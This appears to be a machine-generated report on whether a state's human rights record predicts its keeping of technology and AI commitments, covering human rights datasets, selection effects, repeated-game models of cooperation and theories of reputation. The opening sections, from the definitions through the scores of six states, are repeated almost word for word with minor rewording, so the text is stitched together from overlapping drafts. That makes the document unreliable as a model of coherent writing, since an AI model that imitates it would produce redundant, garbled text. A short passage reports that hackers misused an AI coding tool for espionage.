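# Does a State's Human Rights Record Predict Whether It Keeps Its Technology Commitments?

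## What counts as a human rights record and as keeping a commitment

A government's human rights record is how far it respects its people's rights in practice. Political scientists usually measure it with yearly scores for killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. A technology commitment is a promise to limit, control or disclose the making, use or export of a technology. Governments have made such promises about nuclear material, nerve gas, missile parts, advanced chips and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Some of these promises are in treaties and others are in declarations without legal force. Scholars of international relations and international law have argued for decades over why states keep their word, and part of that argument is whether a government's treatment of its own people helps to predict it.

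When a government that jails or tortures its critics signs a promise about a technology, other governments must decide how far to rely on that promise. In November 2023 the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit in Britain. The next month it began a mass trial of 84 people. According to CIVICUS Monitor's *Middle East and North Africa*, more than 60 of them were activists whom the state was already holding past the end of their sentences. Some defendants received life terms, and Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights defender, got another 15 years. Most people would trust the signature less after reading about the trial. To judge whether they would be right, we need to know what a human rights record measures and what counts as keeping a promise.

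### How researchers score a record

The Political Terror Scale covers about 200 countries and territories from 1976 onward and scores each one from 1 to 5 for every year. According to *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025), at least two coders read the same annual report on a country and score it separately. Their scores match about 80% of the time, and they settle the rest by discussion or by calling in a third coder. Level 1 means a secure rule of law in which torture is rare. Political imprisonment is extensive at Level 3. Murders, disappearances and torture are a common part of life at Level 4, and the terror reaches the whole population at Level 5. Coders weigh the kind of abuse, its frequency and the share of people exposed to it. They must ignore what they know from other sources, and they pick the milder level when torn between two. Scores depend heavily on the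 wording of the reports. Under the Political Terror Scale's *Coding Rules*, "reports" of torture count for less than "widespread" torture, which counts for less than "systematic" torture.

Coders separately score the annual reports from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. The Political Terror Scale release for 2024 shows how much a score depends on the choice of report.

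| Source of the report | Reports scored | At Level 1 | At Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 153 | 32 (21%) | 35 (23%) |
| Human Rights Watch | 104 | 7 (7%) | 39 (38%) |
| US State Department | 198 | 65 (33%) | 37 (19%) |

If repressive states are those at Level 4 or 5, each of the three sources yields between 35 and 39 of them. As shares of the countries each source covers, these counts differ by a factor of two because Human Rights Watch writes about fewer countries and, judging by the scores, more troubled ones. A researcher who wants the fraction of repressive states that break some treaty can therefore change the group under study by switching sources. Averaging the three scores to fill the gaps does not help much, and Political Terror Scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* advises against it.

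CIRI, the Cingranelli-Richards dataset, also draws on the Amnesty and State Department reports, but its coders score torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment separately, then add the scores into an index from 0 to 8. Readers can therefore see which abuses account for a bad total.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, uses answers from about 3,500 country experts instead of reports and combines them with a statistical model. According to Our World in Data's *Physical violence index* (2026), V-Dem's physical violence index runs from 0 to 1 and covers only torture and political killings. The wider index in Our World in Data's *Human rights index* (2026) adds forced labour, property rights and the freedoms of movement, religion, expression and association. Two studies that both use "V-Dem human rights data" may therefore measure rather different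 things.

All the report-based scores are hard to compare over time because information about abuses has grown, as Clark et al. (2010) point out in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*. A country whose police behaved identically in 1985 and 2015 could look worse in 2015 because more monitors were watching. The political scientist Christopher Fariss and his co-authors deal with this by treating each published score as a noisy sign of an unobserved, or latent, level of protection. They estimate that level from many datasets and allow the standard behind the yearly reports to tighten over time. Our World in Data's *Physical Integrity Rights Score* (2022) contains their estimates for 1946 to 2019. The correction matters most for trends, and it later altered the findings on treaty ratification.

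### What the scores leave out

Coders for the Political Terror Scale count only what a state's agents do inside its own borders. Haschke illustrates the rule with two deaths from 2019. A 19-year-old conscript died at a base in Russia's Voronezh region after his commander beat him, according to a Russian rights group, and his death counts towards Russia's score. The killing of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in Berlin that August does not, although German prosecutors concluded that Russian intelligence was behind it. The rule is sensible for most purposes, but it is awkward here because a killing on another state's soil looks more like a broken promise to a foreign government than a beating in a barracks does.

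The scale also excludes executions that follow a legal process. Saudi Arabia executed 177 people between January and 11 November 2019, 77 of them for drug offences, but this did not affect its score.

Secrecy also distorts human rights scores. K. Chad Clay, a political scientist who co-founded the Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI), notes in Columbia Gorge News (2026) that scores based on public reports undercount abuses, and by more in some countries than in others. Closed and highly repressive states hide the most, so the real gap between a closed country and an open one with a critical press is probably larger than the gap between their scores. HRMI tries to avoid this problem by surveying human rights lawyers and researchers directly, and has so far covered about 62 countries.

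The State Department publishes no human rights report on the United States, so the American score in the series based on its reports is always missing, as Haschke (2019) records in an earlier edition of the codebook. The edition on 2024 also dropped several categories of violation, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025), and Clay sees a growing bias in favour of the administration's foreign allies. Coders score each country as if its report were accurate and complete, so an abuse that the department stops mentioning will appear in the data to have stopped.

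### Where six states stand

The states whose AI pledges matter most are the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia. They fall into two widely separated groups on Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025* (2025), a broad measure that counts economic as well as personal freedoms. It ranks the United States 15th, the United Kingdom 19th, Saudi Arabia 148th, China 149th and Russia 152nd.

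The Emirates belong in the low group. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores political rights and civil liberties in 2025 on 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100 points. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* report gives the country 18, compared with 12 for Russia and 9 for China for the same year. Saudi Arabia scored 9 in Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), which covers 2024. The United States scores far higher, but it has lost 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties, and is now at its lowest score since the 100-point series began in 2002.

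The United States ranks much lower when the measure covers only physical abuse. Clay reports that on the Human Rights Scores, which Fariss and his co-authors maintain, it never ranked above 109th of more than 190 countries between 2010 and 2021. From 2003 on, it had the worst or second-worst score each year among high-income OECD members, a group that includes the United Kingdom. Some of the gap between 15th and 109th may exist because small countries tend to have better records and fill the upper places in a long list, but I suspect most of it comes from what each index counts.

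## What counts as a human rights record and as keeping a commitment

A government's human rights record is how far it respects its people's rights in practice. Political scientists usually measure it with yearly scores for killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. A technology commitment is a promise to limit, control or disclose the making, use or export of a technology. Governments have made such promises about nuclear material, nerve gas, missile parts, advanced chips and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Some are in treaties and others are in declarations without legal force. Scholars of international relations and international law have argued for decades over why states keep their word, including whether a government's treatment of its own people helps predict whether it will.

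When a government that jails or tortures its critics signs a promise about a technology, other governments must decide whether that record is a reason to rely on the promise less. In November 2023 the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit in Britain. The next month it began a mass trial of 84 people. According to CIVICUS Monitor's *Middle East and North Africa*, more than 60 of them were activists whom the state was already holding past the end of their sentences. Some defendants received life terms, and Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights defender, got another 15 years. Most people would trust the signature less after reading about the trial. To judge whether they would be right, we need to know what a human rights record measures and what counts as keeping a promise.

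### How researchers score a record

The Political Terror Scale rates some 200 countries and territories from 1 to 5 for every year from 1976 onward. According to *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025), at least two coders read the same annual report on a country and score it separately. Their scores match about 80% of the time, and they settle the rest by discussion or by calling in a third coder. Level 1 means the rule of law is secure and torture is rare. At Level 3 political imprisonment is extensive, at Level 4 murders, disappearances and torture are a common part of life, and at Level 5 the terror reaches the whole population. Coders weigh the kind of abuse, its frequency and the share of people who suffer it. They must ignore whatever they know from other sources, and when they hesitate between two levels they pick the milder one. Scores depend a good deal on the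 report's wording, because the Political Terror Scale's *Coding Rules* rank "widespread" torture above "reports" of torture, and "systematic" torture above "widespread".

The annual reports come from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, and coders score each source separately. The Political Terror Scale release for 2024 shows how much the choice of report matters.

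| Source of the report | Reports scored | At Level 1 | At Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 153 | 32 (21%) | 35 (23%) |
| Human Rights Watch | 104 | 7 (7%) | 39 (38%) |
| US State Department | 198 | 65 (33%) | 37 (19%) |

If states at Level 4 or 5 count as repressive, there are between 35 and 39 of them in each of the three sources. But the share of scored countries that are repressive differs by a factor of two, because Human Rights Watch writes about fewer countries and, judging by the scores, more troubled ones. A researcher comparing repressive states with the rest can therefore change the comparison group just by switching sources. Political Terror Scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* warns against averaging the scores to fill the gaps.

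CIRI, the Cingranelli-Richards dataset, also draws on the Amnesty and State Department reports, but its coders score torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment separately and add the results into an index from 0 to 8. Readers can therefore see which abuse accounts for a bad total.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg, uses a statistical model to combine the judgements of about 3,500 country experts. Its physical violence index runs from 0 to 1 and covers only torture and political killings (Our World in Data, *Physical violence index*, 2026). A wider index also covers forced labour, property rights and the freedoms of movement, religion, expression and association (Our World in Data, *Human rights index*, 2026). Two studies that use "V-Dem human rights data" may therefore be measuring rather different things.

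All the report-based scores are hard to compare across years. Clark et al. (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, point out that information about abuses has grown over time. A country whose police behaved identically in 1985 and 2015 could look worse in 2015 because more monitors were watching. Christopher Fariss and his co-authors deal with this by treating each published score as a noisy measure of a true level of protection that nobody observes directly. They estimate that level from many datasets at once and allow the standard behind the yearly reports to become stricter over time. Our World in Data's *Physical Integrity Rights Score* (2022) publishes their estimates for 1946 to 2019. The correction matters most for trends, and it later changed Fariss's findings on treaty ratification.

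### What the scores leave out

Coders for the Political Terror Scale count only what a state's agents do inside its own borders. Haschke illustrates the rule with Russia in 2019. Russia's score includes the death of a 19-year-old conscript at a base in the Voronezh region, whose commander had beaten him, according to a Russian rights group. It excludes the killing of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili in Berlin that August, although German prosecutors concluded that Russian intelligence was behind it. The rule is sensible for most purposes but awkward for this question, because a killing on another state's soil looks more like a broken promise to a foreign government than a beating in a barracks does.

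The scale also excludes executions that follow a legal process. Coders did not count any of the 177 people Saudi Arabia executed between January and 11 November 2019, 77 of them for drug offences.

K. Chad Clay, a political scientist who co-founded the Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI), notes in Columbia Gorge News (2026) that scores built on public reports understate abuses, and that the reports miss most where governments are opaque or highly repressive. So the real difference in abuses between an open country with a critical press and a closed one is probably larger than the difference in their scores. HRMI tries to avoid this problem by questioning human rights lawyers and researchers directly, and its data now cover 62 countries.

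The State Department publishes no human rights report on the United States, so the American score in the series based on its reports is always missing, as Haschke (2019) records in an earlier edition of the codebook. The reports on 2024 also dropped several categories of violation that earlier editions had covered, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin* (2025), and Clay sees a growing bias in favour of the administration's foreign allies. Coders score each country as if its report were accurate and complete, so when the department stops mentioning an abuse, the data will look as if the abuse had ended.

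### Where six states stand

The states whose AI pledges matter most are the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia. The Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025* (2025), which counts economic as well as personal freedoms, ranks the United States 15th and the United Kingdom 19th, but Saudi Arabia 148th, China 149th and Russia 152nd.

The United Arab Emirates belongs in the low-scoring group. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores political rights and civil liberties in 2025 on 25 indicators, for a total of up to 100. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* report gives the country 18, and the same year's results give Russia 12 and China 9. Saudi Arabia scored 9 in *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025), which covers 2024. The US score has fallen 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties, and is now the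 lowest since the 100-point series began in 2002.

A State's standing can change when the measure covers only physical abuse. Clay reports that on the Human Rights Scores, built by Fariss and colleagues, the United States never ranked above 109th of more than 190 countries between 2010 and 2021. From 2003 on, it had the worst or second-worst score each year among the high-income members of the OECD, a group that includes the United Kingdom. Some of the gap between 15th and 109th may come from small countries, which tend to have better records and would take many of the top places in such a long list. The rest presumably reflects what each index counts. China and Saudi Arabia both score 9 with Freedom House but differ on physical safety. HRMI's *How well is Saudi Arabia respecting people's human rights?* (2025) gives Saudi Arabia 4.2 out of 10 for safety from the state and China 2.3.

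Human rights records also change. HRMI found that the United States got significantly worse in 2025 on eight of the nine civil and political rights it measures. Its experts took into account American airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which killed at least 123 people that year and which a coder for the Political Terror Scale would have to ignore. V-Dem reported that the American score on its Liberal Democracy Index fell 24% in a single year. A technology commitment may run for decades, so the government that has to keep it can be rather different from the one that was scored when it was signed.

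### Ratification, compliance and treaty effect

People who say that a state "kept" a treaty may mean several things. Ratification is the formal act by which a state becomes legally bound. Compliance is behaviour that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state does under a treaty and what it would have done without it. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied 166 countries over nearly forty years and asked separately whether countries do what their treaties require and whether joining makes them more likely to do it.

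Compliance with a treaty is different from the treaty's effect on a state's behavior. Austria has ratified the 1971 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed and complies with it perfectly, but the treaty has no effect on its behavior because Austria has no coast, has no nuclear weapons and wants none. A government that ratifies a ban on torture and then halves the amount of torture in its prisons is still breaking the treaty, even though the treaty may have contributed to the reduction.

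Ratification alone is very weak evidence of how a state treats its people. Hafner-Burton (2012), in *International Regimes for Human Rights*, reviews evidence that states which murder, torture and kidnap belong to the main treaties against those acts about as often as states that protect their people reasonably well. For both kinds of state, the chance of having joined one of these treaties rose from about 20% in the early 1980s to well over 90% three decades later. Many AI pledges are declarations that nobody ratifies, so they can be judged only by compliance and effect.

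### The selection effect

States that join a treaty may behave better than those that don't because they already differed before joining, which is called a selection effect. For example, imagine a hundred states and a treaty against some weapon. Forty states have a strong interest in the weapon, and half of them will build it. Sixty have little interest, and a tenth of them will build it. The states with little interest give up almost nothing by signing, so most of them join, while most of the others stay out. Even if the treaty changes no state's behaviour, the states that joined will build the weapon less often than those that did not.

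| | Joined | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong interest | 10 states, 5 build | 30 states, 15 build |
| Little interest | 50 states, 5 build | 10 states, 1 builds |
| All | 60 states, 10 build (17%) | 40 states, 16 build (40%) |

States that joined the treaty look more than twice as restrained as those that didn't, even though the treaty had no effect. You can see this only by comparing states with the same interest, within each row. In the top row, half of the states build whether or not they joined, and in the row below, a tenth do.

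Real treaties attract members in a similar way. Hafner-Burton describes research on the International Criminal Court in which the states most eager to join were peaceful democracies, whose nationals were unlikely ever to be prosecuted there. Other research in her review found that repressive governments avoided treaties with extra monitoring. But selection can also run the other way, so no one can tell in advance the direction of the distortion. Hathaway found that countries that ratify human rights treaties generally have better ratings than those that don't, but once she allowed for other influences, ratification was often associated with worse ratings than she expected. One explanation she offers is that countries with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify.

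The same arithmetic applies to human rights records. Suppose all hundred states sign the ban, and the left column now holds the 60 states with decent records and the right column the 40 repressive ones. Repressive states may want the weapon more often, perhaps because rulers who fear their own people also fear their neighbours. In this example, 40% of the repressive states break the ban, compared with 17% of the others. A repressive record is therefore a good reason to trust a signatory less if we know nothing else about it. Once we know how much it wants the weapon, we learn nothing more from its record, because states in the same row break the ban at the same rate whatever their records.

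Whether a poor record goes together with later violations is therefore a separate question from whether it improves a prediction that already accounts for the state's interests, its capability and how the parties check on one another. In the example, the record goes together with violations but doesn't improve such a prediction. It would do both if repressive states also broke the ban more often than other states with the same interest in the weapon. Because interests are hard to observe from outside, a record that adds nothing in principle could still be a useful stand-in for them.

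This report considers three views of what a human rights record reveals about a state. The first is that a government that breaks its commitments to its own people is unreliable in general and will also break its commitments to other governments, whatever the subject. The second is that the record reveals nothing beyond the agreements it concerns, because a state keeps or breaks each promise according to its interests, its capability and the verification that comes with that promise. The third is that keeping commitments depends on whether a country has courts, a legislature and a free press that can hold its government to its word, and that a bad record matters as a sign that they are missing.

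## The view that repression at home signals unreliability abroad

The best case for distrusting a repressive government assumes that all governments are selfish and differ only in how patient they are, so it doesn't depend on cruel rulers also being dishonest. A government that respects its people's rights gives up something now, such as the chance to jail a rival before an election, in return for later benefits, perhaps foreign investment. Keeping a bargain with another government is similar, because it means giving up the immediate gains from cheating for later ones. So a government that is willing to wait for benefits at home should also be more willing to wait for them abroad.

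### Why patient governments keep bargains

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit a weapon, and each decides every year whether to keep the agreement or break it. Political scientists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four possible payoffs each year. A government that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it gets T (temptation), and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). Each gets R (reward) if both keep it and P (punishment) if both break it. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. If the game lasted only a year, each government would do better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other did, so both would break it and get P, although both would prefer R.

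Repetition gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose that any breach ends cooperation for good, and let w be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If w is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today, so the government has a discount rate of 10%. A government that always keeps the agreement gets R every year, and the whole stream is worth

R + wR + w²R + … = R / (1 − w).

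A government that breaks the agreement gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth

T + wP / (1 − w).

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and collecting the terms in w gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a government gains in the year it cheats. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, which is what it loses in each later year. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. S does not appear in the fraction because the government that cheats first never receives it.

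| Weight on next year (w) | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.67 |

A government that gives the future a weight of 0.4 cheats in the first year, and a partner that knew this would not have signed. The agreement survives only if both governments have a weight of at least 0.5. Even then, they may fail to cooperate, because a government that expects its partner to cheat every year does best by cheating too.

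The threshold also rises with the temptation. If the temptation goes from 5 to 9, perhaps because the weapon has become much more useful, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. A government with a weight of 0.6 would keep the agreement with the smaller temptation and break the one with the larger. So a patient government is more reliable than an impatient one facing the same payoffs, but it can be less reliable than an impatient one facing smaller temptations.

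### Respecting rights as a costly signal

A government cannot observe how much another government values the future. The legal scholar Eric Posner based a theory of social norms on this difficulty in *Law and Social Norms* (2000), which McAdams reviewed at length in *Signaling Discount Rates* (2001). Posner argued that people look for patient partners, meaning those with low discount rates, so everyone wants to seem patient. Patient people can prove that they are by making a sacrifice that impatient people would find too great.

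Posner's example is a gift at the start of a relationship that will later pay each partner 10. A patient person discounts this by 10% and values it at 9, while an impatient person discounts it by 30% and values it at 7. Only the patient person would give a gift that costs 8, so the gift identifies the giver as patient. But if the only gifts on sale cost 5 or 10, both people would give the cheaper one and neither would give the other, so the gift wouldn't show who is patient. Posner assumes that both kinds of people are equally selfish and differ only in their discount rates.

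David Moore, another legal scholar, applied this idea to governments in *A Signaling Theory of Human Rights Compliance* (2003). He wanted to explain why self-interested governments respect human rights even when nobody pressures them. According to Bradford's *International Legal Compliance*, Moore's answer was that they do so to maintain and raise their status among states that deal with one another constantly. Under the theory, as Geisinger and Stein describe it in *Expressive International Law* (2007), states that both join human rights treaties and comply with them show the lowest discount rates, and states that do neither are the most likely to abandon cooperation.

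Moore accepted that patient and impatient states will both send a signal if it requires little enough sacrifice or brings a large enough benefit. Ratifying a treaty with weak monitoring therefore reveals little about a state, just as a person reveals little by buying the gift that costs 5, which patient and impatient people are both willing to buy. Refraining from torture and political imprisonment can require a much greater sacrifice from a ruler. On a theory of this kind, a state's human rights record is better evidence of its patience than the treaties it has signed.

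Some treaty commitments are more burdensome than others, though. Hong and Uzonyi (2018), in *Deeper Commitment to Human Rights Treaties*, examine optional provisions that let individual citizens complain to a treaty's monitors. These provisions add scrutiny without adding to what the state must do. Hong and Uzonyi argue that by accepting them, a government shows that it does not fear instability or expect to need the forbidden abuses, and that investors then see the country as less risky. The argument supports Moore's general idea, but such a signal partly reflects how secure the government is, which is different from how patient it is.

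### One reputation for all promises

Repression at home can signal unreliability abroad only if other governments are willing to apply what they learn from a country's prisons to its promises about weapons or technology. The simplest reason to do so is that a state has a single reputation for keeping its word. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) models how such a reputation could work. In the model, other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as complying costs it no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y. A good reputation is valuable because a state can get more in return for credible promises.

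Suppose X is 8 and Y is 3. If compliance costs 5, a state with a bad reputation improves it by complying, because the others didn't expect it to, and a state with a good reputation damages it by breaking its promise. Compliance that costs almost nothing doesn't affect either state's reputation, as in Guzman's example of a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. If compliance costs 20, a breach has no effect either, because everyone expected it.

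If a state has a single reputation across all issues, a government that tortures prisoners in breach of a treaty loses credibility in every other negotiation. But Guzman's model also limits how much observers can learn from repression. A government with a good record loses reputation if it begins mass arrests, but a notorious police state that arrests another hundred dissidents does not, because everyone expected the arrests. And if a ruler would lose power by respecting rights, the incentive to repress may be so strong that almost any ruler in that position would do so, whatever their general attitude to promises.

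Guzman leaves open how far a state's conduct on one subject affects its reputation on another, though he finds complete separation implausible. Others, notably George Downs and Michael Jones, argue that a state has a different reputation for each subject.

Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), give a different reason to think that a state's standing carries over from one treaty to another. They argue that states normally tend to comply, and that other states expect a modern state to be a member in good standing of the treaty system. This would make a government with a bad record on any important treaty somewhat suspect on all of them. But the Chayeses also think that deliberate cheating is rare. As Bradford summarises their argument, most breaches come from vague treaty language or from a state's lack of capacity to do what it promised. Such breaches are little evidence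 of bad faith. Lack of capacity may explain why badly trained police beat suspects in a poor country, but it is a poor explanation of a mass trial of dissidents, which takes considerable capacity to organise.

### What experiments show about leaders and officials

There is some evidence that observers judge leaders' foreign conduct by what they do at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that a domestic choice affects a leader's reputation abroad to the extent that the costs at stake resemble those of an international crisis and the issue is prominent compared with foreign policy. They tested this with conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a case at random to estimate the effect of each one separately. Many domestic choices had significant effects on a leader's reputation, and there was some evidence that certain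 choices mattered as much as whether the leader had fought in an earlier international crisis.

That result is striking because scholars had mostly looked for the sources of reputation in foreign policy, but it concerns a reputation for resolve. The formal model in the appendix to *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* represents how a country's costly action changes another country's belief about whether it will stand firm when challenged. A leader who sends soldiers against protesters may well look more willing to fight, but this does not imply that the leader looks less likely to honour an arms agreement. Guzman treats a reputation for toughness as separate from a reputation for compliance.

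Renshon, Dafoe and Huth propose in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that reputations attach more strongly to actors with more influence over a decision. If they are right, a personal dictatorship's reputation belongs largely to the dictator, and other states would have to judge the country's reliability again when a successor took over.

The link between patience and promises has more direct support. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), recruited 95 American policy elites with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior executives. Each read about a trade agreement and rated the chance that they would sign it on a five-point scale, with each point covering 20 percentage points. A randomly chosen group read that an independent body would promptly punish violators, and the rest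 read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment. The researchers then told everyone that there was a 50% chance their own country would fail to meet its obligations, reminded them that failure could reduce its credibility, and asked them to rate their chance of signing again.

Willingness to sign fell by 0.74 points on average, or about 15 percentage points. The number who put their chance of signing above 60% fell by about two fifths. Enforcement mechanisms made little difference. The risk of default reduced willingness by only about 3 percentage points more when the agreement had one, and this gap was not statistically significant.

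The researchers measured patience by offering each person twenty choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. People who more often chose the later payment reacted more strongly to the risk of default. After controlling for risk aversion and initial willingness to sign, the most patient people became about 11 percentage points less likely to sign than the least patient, a difference about 70% as large as the warning's average effect.

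The result fits the theory that patient people care more about the long-term consequences of breaking a promise. But the researchers could not assign patience at random, so something else that patient people have in common may explain the result. The participants were all American, and they were deciding whether to make a promise, not whether to keep one. The experiment supports the step from patience to reliability, but it did not test the step from repression to impatience because it did not measure attitudes to human rights.

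Hafner-Burton and colleagues also give examples of false promises by governments with very different human rights records. Russia belongs to eleven of eighteen global human rights treaties and openly violates them. The United States negotiated and signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in the late 1990s without a politically workable plan for making the cuts it required. The European Union joined the World Trade Organization while keeping a ban on hormone-treated beef that probably broke the new rules. Three examples cannot establish how often each kind of government breaks its promises, but they show that a government that treats its citizens decently may still break them.

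### Whether repression is a sign of impatience

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from repression to impatience. Rulers may repress because they plan to stay in power for a long time. A ruler who wants to hand power to a son in twenty years has more reason to crush the opposition now than one who expects to leave soon with a foreign bank account. The first ruler pays for police today, and perhaps loses foreign aid, to be safe later. In that case, repression is a sign of patience. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, found that dictatorships that sign the torture convention tend to torture more than those that do not. The signatories also stay in power longer. Rulers who expect to last have good reason to care about future benefits, including those from keeping agreements.

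The theory has another problem even if patience does push governments towards respecting rights. A signal is informative only if sending it benefits unreliable governments less than reliable ones. In Posner's example the gift costs everyone 8, and the future gains from cooperation are worth 9 to patient people and 7 to impatient ones, so only the patient give. But some governments lose much more than others by respecting rights, for reasons that have nothing to do with patience. A popular government with secure institutions loses almost nothing by leaving its critics alone, while an unpopular ruler could lose power.

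| | Respecting rights costs 2 | Respecting rights costs 8 | Respecting rights costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient government (gains worth 9) | Respects rights | Respects rights | Represses |
| Impatient government (gains worth 7) | Respects rights | Represses | Represses |

The two governments behave differently only when the cost is 8. If a third of each group, patient and impatient, faces each cost, then a third of the patient governments and two thirds of the impatient ones repress. Repression would then be a useful warning, because it is twice as common among impatient governments. But if only a tenth of each group faces the middle cost and the rest divide evenly between the other two, 45% of patient governments and 55% of impatient ones repress. An observer who saw repression would then learn almost nothing about a government's patience. Nobody knows how many real governments face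 the middle cost, but it is probably not most of them, because secure democracies and besieged dictatorships differ so much.

Critics of signalling theory explain the same behaviour differently. Geisinger and Stein think that governments ratify and comply with treaties because they value the esteem of a group of states. On that account, a poor human rights record suggests that a government cares little for the opinion of the states that promote human rights. It might still care a great deal about the opinion of its neighbours or main trading partners, and keep its agreements with them. McAdams doubts that a low discount rate makes someone a good partner, and he argues that people have better ways to attract partners than signalling that they have one. He points out that the most efficient way to get a reputation for doing something is usually to do it. A government that wants others to trust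 its arms agreements can keep the ones it has made, and that record is better evidence of its reliability on arms than its treatment of prisoners.

### Distrust of China in the AI debate

Some of the people who most distrust China on AI work at American AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ABC News in June, "I don't trust China at all" (Good Morning America, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). He was discussing a pause in AI development, which he said people should at least be willing to try. The pause would have to be verifiable, and all the relevant developers, including America's adversaries, would have to agree to it.

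To explain his reasons, Amodei imagined that China had built Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software. He said China would have used it to attack the United States and help Russia in Ukraine, and might have used it to help Iran or North Korea. These are predictions about hostile acts and alliances. He did not mention China's treatment of its own people or any agreement that China had broken.

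Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, said in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that Chinese companies look for ways around American export controls on chips and set up subsidiaries abroad to get access to American models. In the testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) also said that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the army and intelligence services. He described a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

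Chhabra cites mass surveillance in Xinjiang, social credit systems and the export of authoritarian technology to show how China might use AI if it took the lead, not to predict whether it would keep an agreement. Most of his other evidence is not about broken promises either. For example, a company that evades American export controls breaks American rules, which China never promised to follow. The laws that compel Chinese companies to cooperate with the government are more relevant to an AI pledge, because they mean a company can keep its promise only if the government lets it.

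Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so both men have a commercial interest in restrictions on them. But Amodei's demand for verification is sound even if his opinion of China is too harsh, because faster detection makes cheating less attractive in the repeated game. The calculation with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 assumed that a partner notices cheating after a year. If detection takes two years, the cheater collects T twice before cooperation ends, and the minimum weight on the future needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If detection takes four years, the minimum is about 0.84. If inspectors could find a breach within six months, it would fall to 0.25, and the government with a weight of 0.4, which cheats when detection takes a year, would do better by keeping the agreement.

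## The view that compliance depends on the agreement

Inspections make an agreement safer no matter who signs it. Some scholars go further and argue that a state's conduct under one agreement is usually poor evidence of how it will behave under another, so a government that tortures prisoners may still be a good partner on arms or trade. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) theorize that every state except the newest has several reputations, often very different, and that its partners have good reason to keep them separate.

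### Why states break agreements they value

The theory starts from the observation that states keep their agreements fairly well but far from perfectly, and that the same state often keeps one kind of agreement much more reliably than another. If every breach lost a state the trust of all its partners on every subject, states would almost never break their agreements. National character is a poor explanation for this difference, because an honest person tends to be honest in all their dealings. A state might instead choose to be more reliable on some subjects than on others, but then its partners will notice, and they would be foolish to treat it as having one reputation.

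Downs and Jones attribute the variation to the burden of complying, which changes all the time. In most years, a state gains more from an agreement than it gives up by complying. When a recession or a rebellion makes the burden greater than the gain, the state breaks the agreement until the pressure eases. These shocks do not affect every agreement equally. A mild recession might have quite different effects on a state's loan repayments, its human rights commitments and its compliance with a treaty on pesticides.

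Governments could deter such lapses with harsher penalties, for instance by permanently ending a treaty after a single breach, but they almost never do because they expect to need a lapse themselves one day. Many members of the postwar General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) did not want strict enforcement because they knew that high unemployment would sometimes make tariffs very tempting. An occasional breach is therefore a normal part of most agreements and does not necessarily show that a government has a bad character.

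After a state breaks an agreement, its partners should lower their expectations only for agreements that it values no more than the broken one and that similar shocks make harder to keep. According to Downs and Jones, nobody in Washington had to reassure Germany after a small Haitian force turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince. Although an American policymaker complained that the embarrassment had damaged the country's credibility, German officials would never have supposed that the United States valued its mission in Haiti as much as its defence of Germany.

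The two scholars compare states to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. A customer who has just met him might also cancel a plan to have him look after the house over the winter. A customer who has employed him for years would conclude only that he can't program, and would still trust him with the house.

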